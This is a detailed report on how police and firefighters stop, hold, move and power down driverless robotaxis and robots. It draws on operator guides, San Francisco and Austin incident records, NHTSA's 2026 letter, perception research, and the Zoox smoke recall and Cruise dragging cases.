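# How police and first responders can safely disable autonomous robots and vehicles

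## Stopping, holding, moving and powering down: four different tasks

An autonomous vehicle can drive itself without a person constantly controlling or supervising it. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, carry passengers in a growing number of American cities, and driverless trucks, delivery robots and walking robots also work in public places. First responders (police officers, firefighters, paramedics and emergency dispatchers) encounter these machines in their ordinary work. A robotaxi may block a fire engine, drive towards a burning house, hit a pedestrian or catch fire. Someone at the scene then has to bring it under control, but there is no driver to instruct.

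People often use "disabling" for four different tasks. Responders may need to stop a machine that is moving. If it has already stopped, they may need to immobilise it so that it will not move under its own control until someone releases it. They may also need to move a machine that is in the way. If a machine is damaged or burning, they may need to de-energise it by disconnecting the low-voltage supply (which runs things like locks and screens), the high-voltage supply (which drives the motors), or both.

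Completing one of these tasks does not complete the others. A vehicle that has stopped can move again if nothing is holding it, as a Cruise robotaxi did on October 2, 2023, after a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

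The jobs can also work against each other. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs a fleet of converted Jaguar I-PACE electric cars. According to Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), these cars need a working 12-volt circuit to shift in or out of Park or to release the parking brake. If one crashes across the only open lane and stops in Park, a crew that cuts the 12-volt cables straight away removes part of the electrical hazard and keeps the car from driving off. But it also locks the car in Park, with the brake on, in the lane that the next ambulance needs. Moving the car first clears the lane, but people have to work around a live vehicle in the meantime.

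Tesla's robotaxis have the same dependency. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), Tow Mode, which lets people roll the car a short way, needs low-voltage power. If that power fails, the mode cancels and the parking brake comes on. Cutting the power still leaves some hazards. Waymo tells responders to chock the wheels because a car with a failed transmission or brake can roll whatever state its software is in. Tesla warns that the high-voltage battery always stays energised, and that the shutdown only isolates it from the rest of the car.

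### What does the driving

Most of this vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering society whose J3016 standard sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within set conditions, called its operational design domain, and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself when something goes wrong, so the driver's seat can be empty. At Level 5 the system drives without those limits. Tesla describes its robotaxi as Level 4, and the abilities Waymo lists for the Jaguar match that level. The Jaguar's operational design domain includes rain, fog and every hour of the day, but widespread snow or ice limits driving, and the car may run without a human driver only inside areas Waymo has tested.

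*Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, gives these engineering terms legal definitions that are clear enough to use everywhere. It defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task means steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It excludes choosing the destination and route points, so someone who remotely gives a car a new destination is not legally driving it.

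A vehicle is in autonomous mode when the automated driving system is performing the driving task. It is in conventional mode when a person in the driver's seat has active physical control and the system is disengaged. Neither definition covers the state a responder most wants, a stationary car with the system disengaged and nobody in the driver's seat. Operators also use "autonomous mode" more broadly than the law does. Tesla treats a robotaxi as being in Autonomous Mode even while it is parked or idle, and warns responders in capital letters that a lack of movement does not mean the mode is off. After its passengers get out and shut the doors, the car drives itself to a charger, a car park or another ride, so a robotaxi parked at the kerb may be about to leave.

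When a trip cannot or should not continue, the system tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Texas requires vehicles to be able to do this before they can operate commercially, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. California's definition addresses crash risk but not emergency access, so a car stopped in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on may satisfy it while blocking an ambulance.

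California has a separate, confusing term for that outcome. Under the reporting rules that the California State Assembly paper describes, a "vehicle immobilization" occurs when a driverless car stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Operators must report these events as failures. But the same rules also require remote staff to be able to immobilise a car when responders need it held still. Here, "immobilise" always means deliberately keeping a machine where it is.

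### Advice from a distance, or driving from a distance

Every large robotaxi service has people monitoring its vehicles remotely. These people often cannot drive the vehicles, although responders can easily assume that they can. Under California's definitions, a remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, sets it revised goals or tasks, or alerts it that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. The automated driving system still steers and brakes. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving task in real time, including braking, steering, acceleration and gear changes.

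A police officer may want a robotaxi to reverse three metres so that a hose can pass. A remote driver could reverse it, but a remote assistant can only propose the move, and the car's software then has to find a path it accepts. If that software has failed, the assistant cannot get the car to move, and someone has to come and drive or tow it.

Waymo divides the work among three teams. Remote assistance supports the vehicles. Event response, also remote, talks to the responders and confirms that the car will stay stopped. Roadside assistance comes to the scene in person and is the team whose listed duties include moving the vehicle. Tesla instead tells responders to ask its representative to "move the vehicle remotely", which could mean either driving it remotely or giving the automated system a new instruction.

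The legal line between remote assistance and remote driving is not always clear. SB 1246, a bill before the California Assembly in July 2026, would require commercial driverless vehicles to have a manual override, a control at the vehicle that lets someone present stop or drive it. Failing that, remote staff would have to be able to put the vehicle in neutral in an emergency, presumably so that people could push it. According to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's analysis of the bill, *SB 1246* (2026), either a remote assistant or a remote driver could do this. But the bill also lists shifting the transmission among the actions that make someone a remote driver. On a strict reading, an assistant who put the vehicle in neutral would briefly become a driver.

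### Nobody to signal to, and a button that does nothing

An officer who stops an ordinary car relies on the driver for nearly everything. The driver notices the lights, picks a place to pull over, understands a pointed finger, lowers the window, switches off the car and gets out when told. In a robotaxi, the software has to notice the lights and interpret the gestures. Waymo and Tesla both say they designed their cars to respond to signals from first responders, in Tesla's case "clearly visible" hand signals. The car has to recognize a raised palm from its camera images, and the officer can't look at a driver's face to see whether the signal was understood.

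Passengers are a poor substitute because California law defines a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle, and often there is no passenger. Using state data, Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles with nobody aboard.

While Waymo's Jaguar is in autonomous mode, the start-stop button will not turn the car off, and the gear selector and parking-brake switch do not respond either. The responder first has to call Waymo, or press a steering-wheel button that opens a call, and ask staff to authorise manual mode. The start-stop button then works normally. The lockout presumably exists to stop passengers from shutting down the car in moving traffic, which is a sound reason, but it also stops firefighters from doing so. Waymo says responders can also use the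 controls to check the mode, because if the gears change or the car switches off by hand, autonomous mode has ended.

Some ordinary actions still affect these vehicles. The Jaguar will not drive itself while any door is open, and an open cabin door has a similar effect on Tesla's robotaxi.

### The machines in public use in late 2026

Waymo does most of the robotaxi driving in the United States. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) also gives a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would have meant doubling the fleet in just over ten weeks. According to Hubbard, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 51,000 a day.

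Texas offers the best official count, because since May 28, 2026 every company that runs driverless vehicles there commercially has needed a state authorisation. The first figures included 577 Waymo vehicles, more than 13 times Tesla's total, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). By mid-November Tesla had 1,507 and Waymo 1,321, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology outlet that follows the register, in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Just over half of Tesla's were Cybercabs, two-seaters built for driverless use, and the rest were Model Y cars.

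Operators add and delete the vehicles on the Texas list themselves, and a registered car may not yet carry passengers. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, noted that the Cybercab count had reached 1,107 by November 26, but riders had spotted only 518 of them. The companies also rank differently by mileage. Waymo was still driving about seven times as far as Tesla nationally each week in October, according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. For a fire crew in Dallas or Austin, the growth probably matters more than the ranking. Within six months, the two companies' registered vehicles in the state rose from a little over 600 to more than 2,800.

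The variety of vehicles is also growing. Waymo publishes separate emergency guides for its two models, the Jaguar and the newer Ojai. According to the California State Assembly paper, 36 companies held California permits to test with a driver on board in June 2026, and six had received permits to test without one.

Mogg (2026) reported in October, in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, that driverless trucks are on public roads in Texas, some with no backup driver. California barred autonomous vehicles as heavy as these trucks until April 28, 2026, the date of the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before a company can haul freight there without a driver, it must log 500,000 test miles with a driver in the cab, at least 100,000 of them in the state.

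Texas registers motor vehicles, so its list leaves out smaller machines such as delivery robots, robot dogs and humanoids, and no regulator appears to publish a comparable count of them. Delivery robots are low, wheeled machines that carry food and parcels along the pavement. Robot dogs walk on four legs and carry cameras and sensors, often for inspection or security work. Humanoids walk on two legs. The four tasks apply to these robots too, but they conflict in different ways. For instance, a humanoid needs power to stay upright, so cutting the supply may bring it down on the person the responder is trying to protect.

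### The usual order of intervention

Responders usually start by letting the machine react on its own. An officer pulls in behind a robotaxi with lights and siren on and waits for it to detect them, pull over and stop. The responder then talks to the operator's remote staff, over a telephone hotline or the car's speakers, and asks them to hold the car still, unlock it or move it. If the whole area has to stay clear, officials can also send an emergency geofence message telling the operator to keep its fleet out. This helps with cars that have not yet arrived but may do little about one that is already stuck.

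After that, the responder opens a door, chocks the wheels, and takes manual control if the operator grants it or the vehicle has an override. On a robot without doors or a driver's seat, the equivalent is an emergency stop, which a person triggers with a single action and which halts hazardous motion regardless of the machine's other commands. Responders cut the power last. Tesla lists its cut loop, a cable that responders sever to shut the car down, as a step to take "if needed", and Waymo's procedure moves to the 12-volt cables if the power button fails.

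The sequence runs roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest, and from the methods that need the most working technology to those that need the least. The car's own reaction depends on its sensors and software, and a call depends on a network and on someone answering. A cable cutter needs none of these, but the responder has to be within arm's reach of the car.

Emergencies do not always leave time for the full sequence. Waymo advises responders to call to have the doors unlocked only if they have time and the battery shows no heat, smoke or fire. Responders who must get in immediately should break a window. If responders cannot reach anyone at Tesla, they should box the car in on all sides with obstacles visible to its cameras before they touch it.

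## The record of driverless vehicles obstructing emergency scenes

San Francisco has the fullest public record of driverless vehicles obstructing emergency crews, because its firefighters recorded the incidents. One of the San Francisco Fire Department's earliest reports describes an incident on April 5, 2022. Just after 4 a.m., the crew of Engine 12 was heading to a working fire when it found a garbage truck stopped in its lane. The crew would normally have driven around the truck, but a Cruise car with nobody in the driver's seat came up the opposite lane and stopped beside it. The engine could not get through until the garbage collector ran over and moved the truck.

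### San Francisco in 2022 and 2023

The count grew quickly the following year. SFist's *SF Fire Chief Fumes Over Self-Driving Robotaxis Blocking First Responders* (2023) reported 39 incidents for the year by June 23, and the fire department had 55 written reports by August 8, according to Mission Local (2023). In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), city officials Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, that the city had received almost 600 reports of incidents of all kinds since driverless service began. They thought this was probably a fraction of the real total. They could not say how often the cars had stopped unexpectedly, because the operators did not disclose it.

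The fire department's reports vary a lot in seriousness. Two of them appear to describe the same hose drill on April 14, 2023, when a Cruise car stopped at the traffic cones and then drove through the jet of water. On March 11, a ladder truck's crew complained about two Cruise cars blocking Geary Street, but the truck was returning from a call without lights or siren. Mission Local describes a much more serious incident on July 14, when a Cruise car blocked both places where a ladder truck could have set up at a burning apartment building with people inside.

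The count rose partly because the department started asking for reports. After an incident on April 26, a senior officer said that many more were probably going unreported and told battalion chiefs to have their crews report them. In June the department introduced a dedicated form. The companies were adding cars over the same months, so the rise reflects some mixture of more obstruction and better record-keeping.

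On August 10, the CPUC voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge passengers and run at all hours, despite objections from San Francisco's first responders (*Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo to Turn Over Safety Data*, The San Francisco Standard, 2023). Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and stalled at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. According to the California State Assembly paper, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet.

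Obstruction therefore led to Cruise's fleet being cut in half, but it was not the direct reason the company lost its permit. The DMV revoked the permit after the October dragging case, amid claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the company.

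### What the vehicles and their operators got wrong

The city sorted its cases mainly by what the vehicle disrupted, such as a crew's journey, a fire station's entrance or work at the scene. Sorting them by what went wrong is more useful to anyone trying to stop or move a vehicle. There are roughly five kinds of failure, and a single incident often involves several: driving into a scene, blocking a path, freezing, ignoring directions and failing to move on request.

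Some vehicles drive into scenes that crews have already closed off. During a windstorm on March 21, 2023, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape on Clay Street and caught a low-hanging trolley wire on their roofs. They continued uphill through a second line of tape until the tension in the wire stopped them. The transit agency had already cut the power to the wire. Cruise employees had to come out, take manual control and back the cars half a block downhill to free them. In October 2025, a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water, a fire battalion chief told city council members, according to The Austin Chronicle.

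A vehicle can also block a path far from the scene. On April 25, 2023, a ladder truck answering a call turned into Roanoke Street, which has a single lane between rows of parked cars. A Waymo coming the other way drove to within ten feet of the truck and stopped. In June, Waymo cars twice blocked the same engine inside its station, two days apart.

A driverless car may also recognise an emergency correctly but freeze in the way. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department said in ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) that an engine ends up "nose to nose" with a Waymo, which detects the siren and stops where it is, blocking the engine. A frozen car can also start again without warning. On May 6, 2023, a Cruise car sat behind a battalion chief's vehicle for 20 minutes, then pulled out and narrowly missed a firefighter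 who was putting away equipment.

Driverless vehicles have also failed to respond properly to people directing them. On April 26, 2023, a fire officer waved his arms and walked towards a Cruise car to direct it around a fire engine. The car eventually moved forward to within about six feet of the engine, which made the situation worse. Police in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco told the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) that the vehicles do not always respond properly when officers direct traffic. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police said in April 2026 that the vehicles respond to traffic signals more than to officers, a problem his department had noticed since July 2023.

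Waymo (2024) offered some evidence to the contrary, announcing that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had confirmed in closed-course tests that Waymo's system could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. Both accounts can be true, because a closed-course test can show that the system is able to read a gesture but gives little evidence of how reliably it does so at night, in a crowd, with several people waving at once.

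The last kind of failure involves the operator as well as the car. On Roanoke Street, the crew asked Waymo's remote employee to move the car into the driveway beside it. The employee said "yes, I understand", but the car did not move, and the ladder truck took another street. On April 29, 2023, a firefighter got into the driver's seat of a Waymo that was blocking a narrow road, but the company would not let the firefighter drive it. On May 9, a Waymo attendant told a firefighter that neither of them could move a car blocking a truck from backing into its station. The car then tried to close its window while the firefighter was still leaning through it. Nicholson and colleagues told the CPUC that both companies had attributed some sample incidents to errors by their remote advisers.

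Some reports include how long an obstruction lasted. Crews recorded times inconsistently, so the cases below are examples and cannot be used to calculate an average. The July case comes from Mission Local, and the others come from the fire department's reports.

| Date in 2023 | Vehicle | What it obstructed | Time | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 21 | Waymo | Battalion chief's vehicle on the way to a call | About 1 minute | Car moved and pulled over |
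| April 18 | Cruise | Working fire on Howard Street | About 10 minutes | Car drove off by itself |
| April 20 | Cruise | Working fire on Sacramento Street | About 8 to 10 minutes after crew contacted Cruise | Cruise backed the car out while an officer held traffic |
| May 30 | Waymo | Building alarm on Noe Street | About 6 minutes | Car reversed and turned round, after remote staff had said a human would have to move it |
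| June 5 | Waymo | Engine leaving its station for an urgent medical call | Over 2 minutes | Car moved during a call with remote staff |
| June 7 | Waymo | Same engine, leaving for another medical call | Over 8 minutes | Waymo put the car into manual mode |
| July 26 | Cruise | Engine at a fire on 18th Avenue | About 30 minutes | Not stated |

City officials told the CPUC that a fire can double in size in one minute, so even the shortest of these delays could matter. When firefighters felt they could not wait, they improvised. On January 22, 2023, a Cruise car kept advancing on crews and hoses after a firefighter shouted at it twice and banged on the hood, so he smashed its window. The officer on Sacramento Street had a wheel chocked, which stopped the car from creeping forward.

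Another crew, following instructions, moved a rectangular fitting, presumably a sensor, on the side of a Cruise car. The car stopped briefly and reported a collision on its screens. It then crept to within 18 inches of the engine, parked beside it and drove away a few minutes later. On July 28, a firefighter put a traffic cone on a Cruise car's hood and refused to remove it until someone arrived in person, although Cruise wanted to move the car remotely. The chock and the cone seem to have worked better than moving the fitting, and neither depended on the car's response.

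Waymo had trained 2,500 responders by mid-2023, including more than 900 San Francisco police officers and firefighters, and now says it has trained more than 35,000 at over 150 agencies. Trained crews probably lose less time working out whom to call. But San Francisco complained in 2023 that the training did not address the problems its crews were having, and that the vehicles and remote advisers needed better training instead.

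### Austin's log and the federal warning

Austin began logging problems with driverless vehicles in 2023. The Texas Tribune reported 230 of them in March 2026, and The Austin Chronicle reported 248 in its coverage of the April 29 council meeting. The log includes collisions, near misses, stalled cars and cars that ignored police directions, and the city does not independently verify the submissions. The total is therefore not a count of obstructed emergencies, and it is more comparable to San Francisco's 600 general reports than to the fire department's 55. The best-known case came on March 1, 2026, when a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

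A police officer drove that car out of the way. TechCrunch has found at least six cases in which responders moved Waymo vehicles themselves. In a filing with the CPUC, Waymo said it knew of two during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Six is a small number for a company that, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), had more than 3,000 vehicles by March 2026, but each case takes a trained person away from the emergency. Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, made this point in Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026). He said people arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

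By spring 2026, some officials thought the problem was getting worse. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes a private meeting between NHTSA and first responders from Austin and San Francisco. The responders said that both the cars' behaviour and Waymo's handling of real emergencies had regressed. But San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, told ABC7 in July that he had seen improvements over the last couple of years.

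The published counts cannot settle that disagreement. The newest San Francisco figure comes from Elias, who said in July that the fire department had 31 internal documents on incidents with driverless vehicles. He gave no starting date, but the 31 cannot be the full record, because the department already had 55 reports by August 2023. If they all date from a single recent year, incidents may be less frequent than in 2023 despite a larger fleet, or crews may have become used to the problem and write fewer reports.

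In a letter dated July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) told developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. The vehicles had driven into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for a system that works as built but is not capable enough for a situation it will meet. That label makes it harder for a company to explain each case as a one-off software fault. The agency also wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases".

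The letter's evidence is weaker than its tone suggests. It mentions "multiple instances" but gives no number, describes no specific case and names no company. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) judged Waymo to be the clear target, and noted that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation, although it often does so over similar concerns. Still, the agency had heard from responders in two cities and can demand crash data from every operator, so its judgement that there is a pattern deserves more weight than any single city's log.

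The letter promised to schedule meetings by the end of July where developers would present their solutions. In the Bloomberg interview, a week after the letter, Morrison said the meetings would take place in the coming weeks. Neither NHTSA nor the developers appear to have published the results. Morrison also described a longer-term plan to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless vehicles, with tests to measure them, and to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. The letter itself sets no measurable standard for how driverless vehicles must perform around an emergency.

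### How much weight the record can bear

These counts can't be converted into a rate, because nobody seems to publish how often driverless vehicles encounter emergency responders. Total mileage and call volume are imperfect substitutes that make obstruction look rare. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly paper, and San Francisco's busiest engine alone answers about 9,100 calls a year. But almost all of those miles were presumably nowhere near an emergency, and a fire chief needs to know what happens when a robotaxi and a fire engine meet, which can't be measured by dividing incidents by total mileage.

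There is no baseline for human drivers either, so San Francisco's reports cannot be used to determine whether robotaxis block fire engines more often than people do. Human-driven vehicles also block them, as the garbage truck did in April 2022 and double-parked cars did on Geary Street. The reports do show a difference in how the obstructions ended. The garbage collector moved the truck after seeing the engine, while several robotaxis stayed put for minutes after someone had explained the problem to their operator.

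The record also depends heavily on who decides to report. In Austin in 2024, the city logged two collisions involving a self-driving car. The reports that companies must file with NHTSA showed more, though fewer than two dozen, by The Texas Tribune's tally. A voluntary log that can miss collisions probably also misses many brief stops in front of ambulances. Duplicate and unverified reports can inflate the count, but the undercount seems likely to be the larger error.

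Until this year, California's DMV learned of stranded driverless vehicles only from social media and the news. New rules should improve the record by requiring operators to report how long each vehicle was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with a scene. However, the rules probably do not cover a car that eventually drives off by itself, such as the Cruise car that sat at the Howard Street fire for ten minutes or the Waymo that turned itself round on Noe Street. The new data may leave out much of what firefighters complained about in 2023.

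The record contains few documented injuries to patients. Austin's emergency medical service said the ambulance blockage in March had no significant effect on patient care. AI Incident Database's *San Francisco emergency services* lists an earlier case in which initial accounts blamed a Cruise car for delaying an ambulance whose patient later died, but later reports cleared the car.

Even so, the lack of documented harm is less reassuring than it looks. In at least four of the San Francisco cases, the crews were lucky that the emergency turned out to be a false alarm or was called off while the car was still in the way. The reports also end when the vehicle moves. The one from June 7, 2023 records that an engine could not leave for a medical call for over eight minutes, but not what happened to the patient. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, says that stalled Waymos delayed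 an ambulance by 40 minutes during the 2025 blackout. Finding out whether such a delay hurt someone would require linking dispatch records to hospital records, which none of the published counts does.

Operators and their supporters also cite overall road safety. Adie Tomer of the Brookings Institution told The Texas Tribune that driverless vehicles already have a much lower fatality rate than human drivers. The California State Assembly paper counts 218 injury crashes involving driverless vehicles reported to NHTSA since 2021, seven of them serious, and two deaths. The Tribune compares Austin's few robotaxi collisions in 2024 with 15,872 crashes of all kinds in the surrounding county, but people drove nearly all the cars, so the comparison proves little without mileage figures.

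If the lower crash rates hold up, they are a good reason to want driverless vehicles on the road, and they should reduce the number of emergencies that crews have to attend. But crash rates are almost no help in measuring obstruction, because they don't count a car that stops ten feet from a ladder truck and stays there. A city could have fewer crashes and still respond more slowly to the ones that happen.

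## How a vehicle recognises an emergency and stops itself

A driverless car often meets an emergency before anyone has contacted its operator, so its own software makes the first decisions. The software has to detect the emergency, classify it, choose a manoeuvre, and then either hold the car still or let it drive on. The incidents in San Francisco and Austin included errors at each of these steps. The Cruise cars that drove through caution tape failed to detect the emergency, and the Waymos that froze in front of fire engines chose the wrong manoeuvre.

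### Detecting sirens, lights, cones and smoke

Driverless cars combine several kinds of sensor because each has limits. A microphone can pick up a siren before the fire engine comes into view, but echoes off buildings make it hard to tell where the sound is coming from. Cameras register colour and flashing, so they are the main way to detect emergency lights, flares and cones. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can locate a fire engine in the dark but can't show whether its lights are on. Thick smoke interferes with both cameras and lidar.

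According to Waymo, its Jaguar identifies responders, emergency vehicles and temporary traffic-control devices from their appearance and from features such as sirens and flashing lights. Tesla's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) says the car uses cameras and "sound detection technology" to detect lights and sirens, and can follow a path marked with cones. Both companies describe what they designed the cars to do but don't say how often it works.

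Emergency lights can make a vehicle harder to detect. In an experiment for *PaniCar* (2025), researchers mounted emergency lights on a grey Ford Fiesta and filmed it with a phone for 30 seconds with the lights off, then 30 seconds with them on. They ran the video through Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector. Its average confidence score for the car peaked at a distance of ten metres. Closer in, the lights saturated the image, and further away, out to 30 metres, the glare hid the car. The experiment tested only one phone and one detector, not a self-driving vehicle's own equipment. A robotaxi with lidar also has another way to find a vehicle behind the glare, which a car that depends on cameras and sound lacks.

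An ambulance also changes how the traffic around it moves. In *SIREN-Bench*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated seven kinds of encounter, such as an ambulance squeezing between two queues or crossing a red light. They tested seven trained programs that predict where nearby vehicles will go. On average, none beat a formula that assumes everything keeps its current speed and direction. The predictions were worst when the emergency vehicle used its right to cross an intersection out of turn, especially at stop signs.

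The team also tested whether five vision-language models, which interpret images and answer in words, could sort videos into normal traffic, near misses and collisions. The most accurate model identified none of the near misses or collisions.

These results suggest that software trained on ordinary traffic performs poorly when one vehicle is allowed to break the rules and the others scatter to let it through. They don't show how a robotaxi would perform. The simulated sensors were on the emergency vehicle itself, and the benchmark labelled every vehicle as a car, so it did not test whether software can tell an ambulance from a van. The team also used the models as released, without training them on emergency scenes.

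### Reading a raised hand

A traffic officer's instruction outranks the traffic light, so a car that obeys the light and ignores the officer makes a serious mistake. Researchers have little public data for training software to follow police signals. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found only one public set of police gestures, with 21 videos of people imitating eight Chinese police signals, some of them indoors. Its labels start after the gesture does, which gives the software more information but may teach it to respond late. *Gesture Matters* (2026) mentions another police dataset, of three-dimensional body poses, so the survey's count was probably too low.

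General-purpose AI models have struggled to classify traffic gestures without special training. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, 2025), they scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed gestures and false alarms. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are probably out of date. But even a baseline that used descriptions written by experts scored only 0.70, which suggests that many of the gestures were ambiguous even after a person had described them carefully, a problem newer models would still face.

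*When Stopping Fails* (2026) notes that researchers usually test gesture recognition in controlled conditions with a limited set of standard signals. It is unclear how well it works in smoke, in bad weather or when something blocks the view. Robotaxi companies presumably have much more footage than academic researchers, and Waymo's system has handled officers' signals on a closed course. But the companies' wording is also cautious. Waymo specifies "customary" instructions and Tesla "clearly visible" signals, and a firefighter waving one arm through smoke while dragging a hose may be giving neither.

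### Choosing where to stop and when to leave

A robotaxi can need to respond to the same siren in different ways. It should clear the way for an ambulance that needs to get past, and can then continue. If the police are pulling it over, it has to stop and stay stopped.

When Tesla's robotaxi detects an emergency vehicle nearby, it slows and yields, or pulls over at the nearest safe place. If an emergency vehicle is following it with both lights and siren on, the robotaxi parks at the first safe place it finds and tries to keep clear of private driveways. On a highway, it first moves to the rightmost lane and may take some time to find a spot. Waymo designed the Jaguar to yield to emergency vehicles, whether they are stationary or approaching from any direction, and to pull over when one flashes its lights from behind.

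An ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi in heavy traffic can look much like a police car making a stop, and the distinction affects how the robotaxi resumes driving. After a traffic stop, Tesla's robotaxi leaves autonomous mode, flashes its hazard lights at about twice the normal rate, and stays still until a Tesla representative moves it or turns autonomous mode back on. If it has only yielded, it stays in autonomous mode without the rapid flashing and may drive off by itself. Waymo's car is supposed to remain stationary throughout a traffic stop, and staff can ask the police whether it may continue.

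Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, makes a vehicle that has no steering wheel and looks the same from the front and the back. Coloured lights show whether it is in autonomous mode. According to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), green indicators on the ends mean that it is, while orange, purple or unlit ones mean that it is not. Only Zoox staff can turn autonomous mode off. A remote operator can play a recorded message saying that the vehicle won't move and that people can approach.

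Sometimes a vehicle has to stop because something on board has failed. An investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC gives the most detailed public account of how a system picks a stopping place. Cruise ranked faults in five levels. With the two mildest, the car could finish its shift or its trip. A more serious fault made it pull over. If it lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. If it lost the whole main system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

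That ranking makes sense for avoiding crashes, because a car that can barely drive should not cross traffic to reach the kerb. But the ranking depends only on the car's own condition, so a badly damaged car would stop in its lane even with an ambulance behind it.

### The Zoox robotaxi that drove into smoke

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas (TNW, *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*) drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The robotaxi braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped, according to the report Zoox submitted to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and responders placed cones across two of the three through-lanes. Nobody was hurt.

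Crews arriving at a fire have more urgent work than marking off the road with cones, so for the first few minutes smoke may be the clearest sign that a driver should keep out. A vehicle that recognises a closed scene mainly by its cones will miss it during those minutes.

Zoox already had a plan that allows its driverless vehicles to operate in light smoke but not heavy smoke in Foster City, California, where the company is based. Such a limit only works if the vehicle can detect when it has reached it, and if the same limit applied in Las Vegas, the robotaxi exceeded it without recognising that it had.

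The recall covered all 105 robotaxis running software that Zoox had released since April 23. The company described the defect as a possible failure to "detect and respond to heavy smoke", but left the form's cause field blank. The cameras and lidar may not have registered the smoke, or the software may have registered it and treated it as harmless. The hard braking suggests that the vehicle detected something late, but the NHTSA filing doesn't establish which failure occurred.

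Zoox notified NHTSA of the recall on July 8, the date of the agency's letter to developers about emergency scenes, and released new software on July 15. The filing contains no test results for the update, and Zoox says this was the only event of its kind, so there is little evidence yet of how well the fix works. In the meantime, Zoox strengthened its existing measures to keep vehicles away from active fires. These measures may be more dependable than the software update because they don't require a vehicle to recognise smoke, although somebody has to tell Zoox about the fire.

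### The Cruise car that moved again

The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023 shows the opposite danger, of a car that stops and then moves when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their findings into a single timeline. The main events, in seconds before or after the car hit the pedestrian, were these:

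| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hit the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise system sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, dragging her |
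| Within 5 | Remote staff connected to its video and sound |
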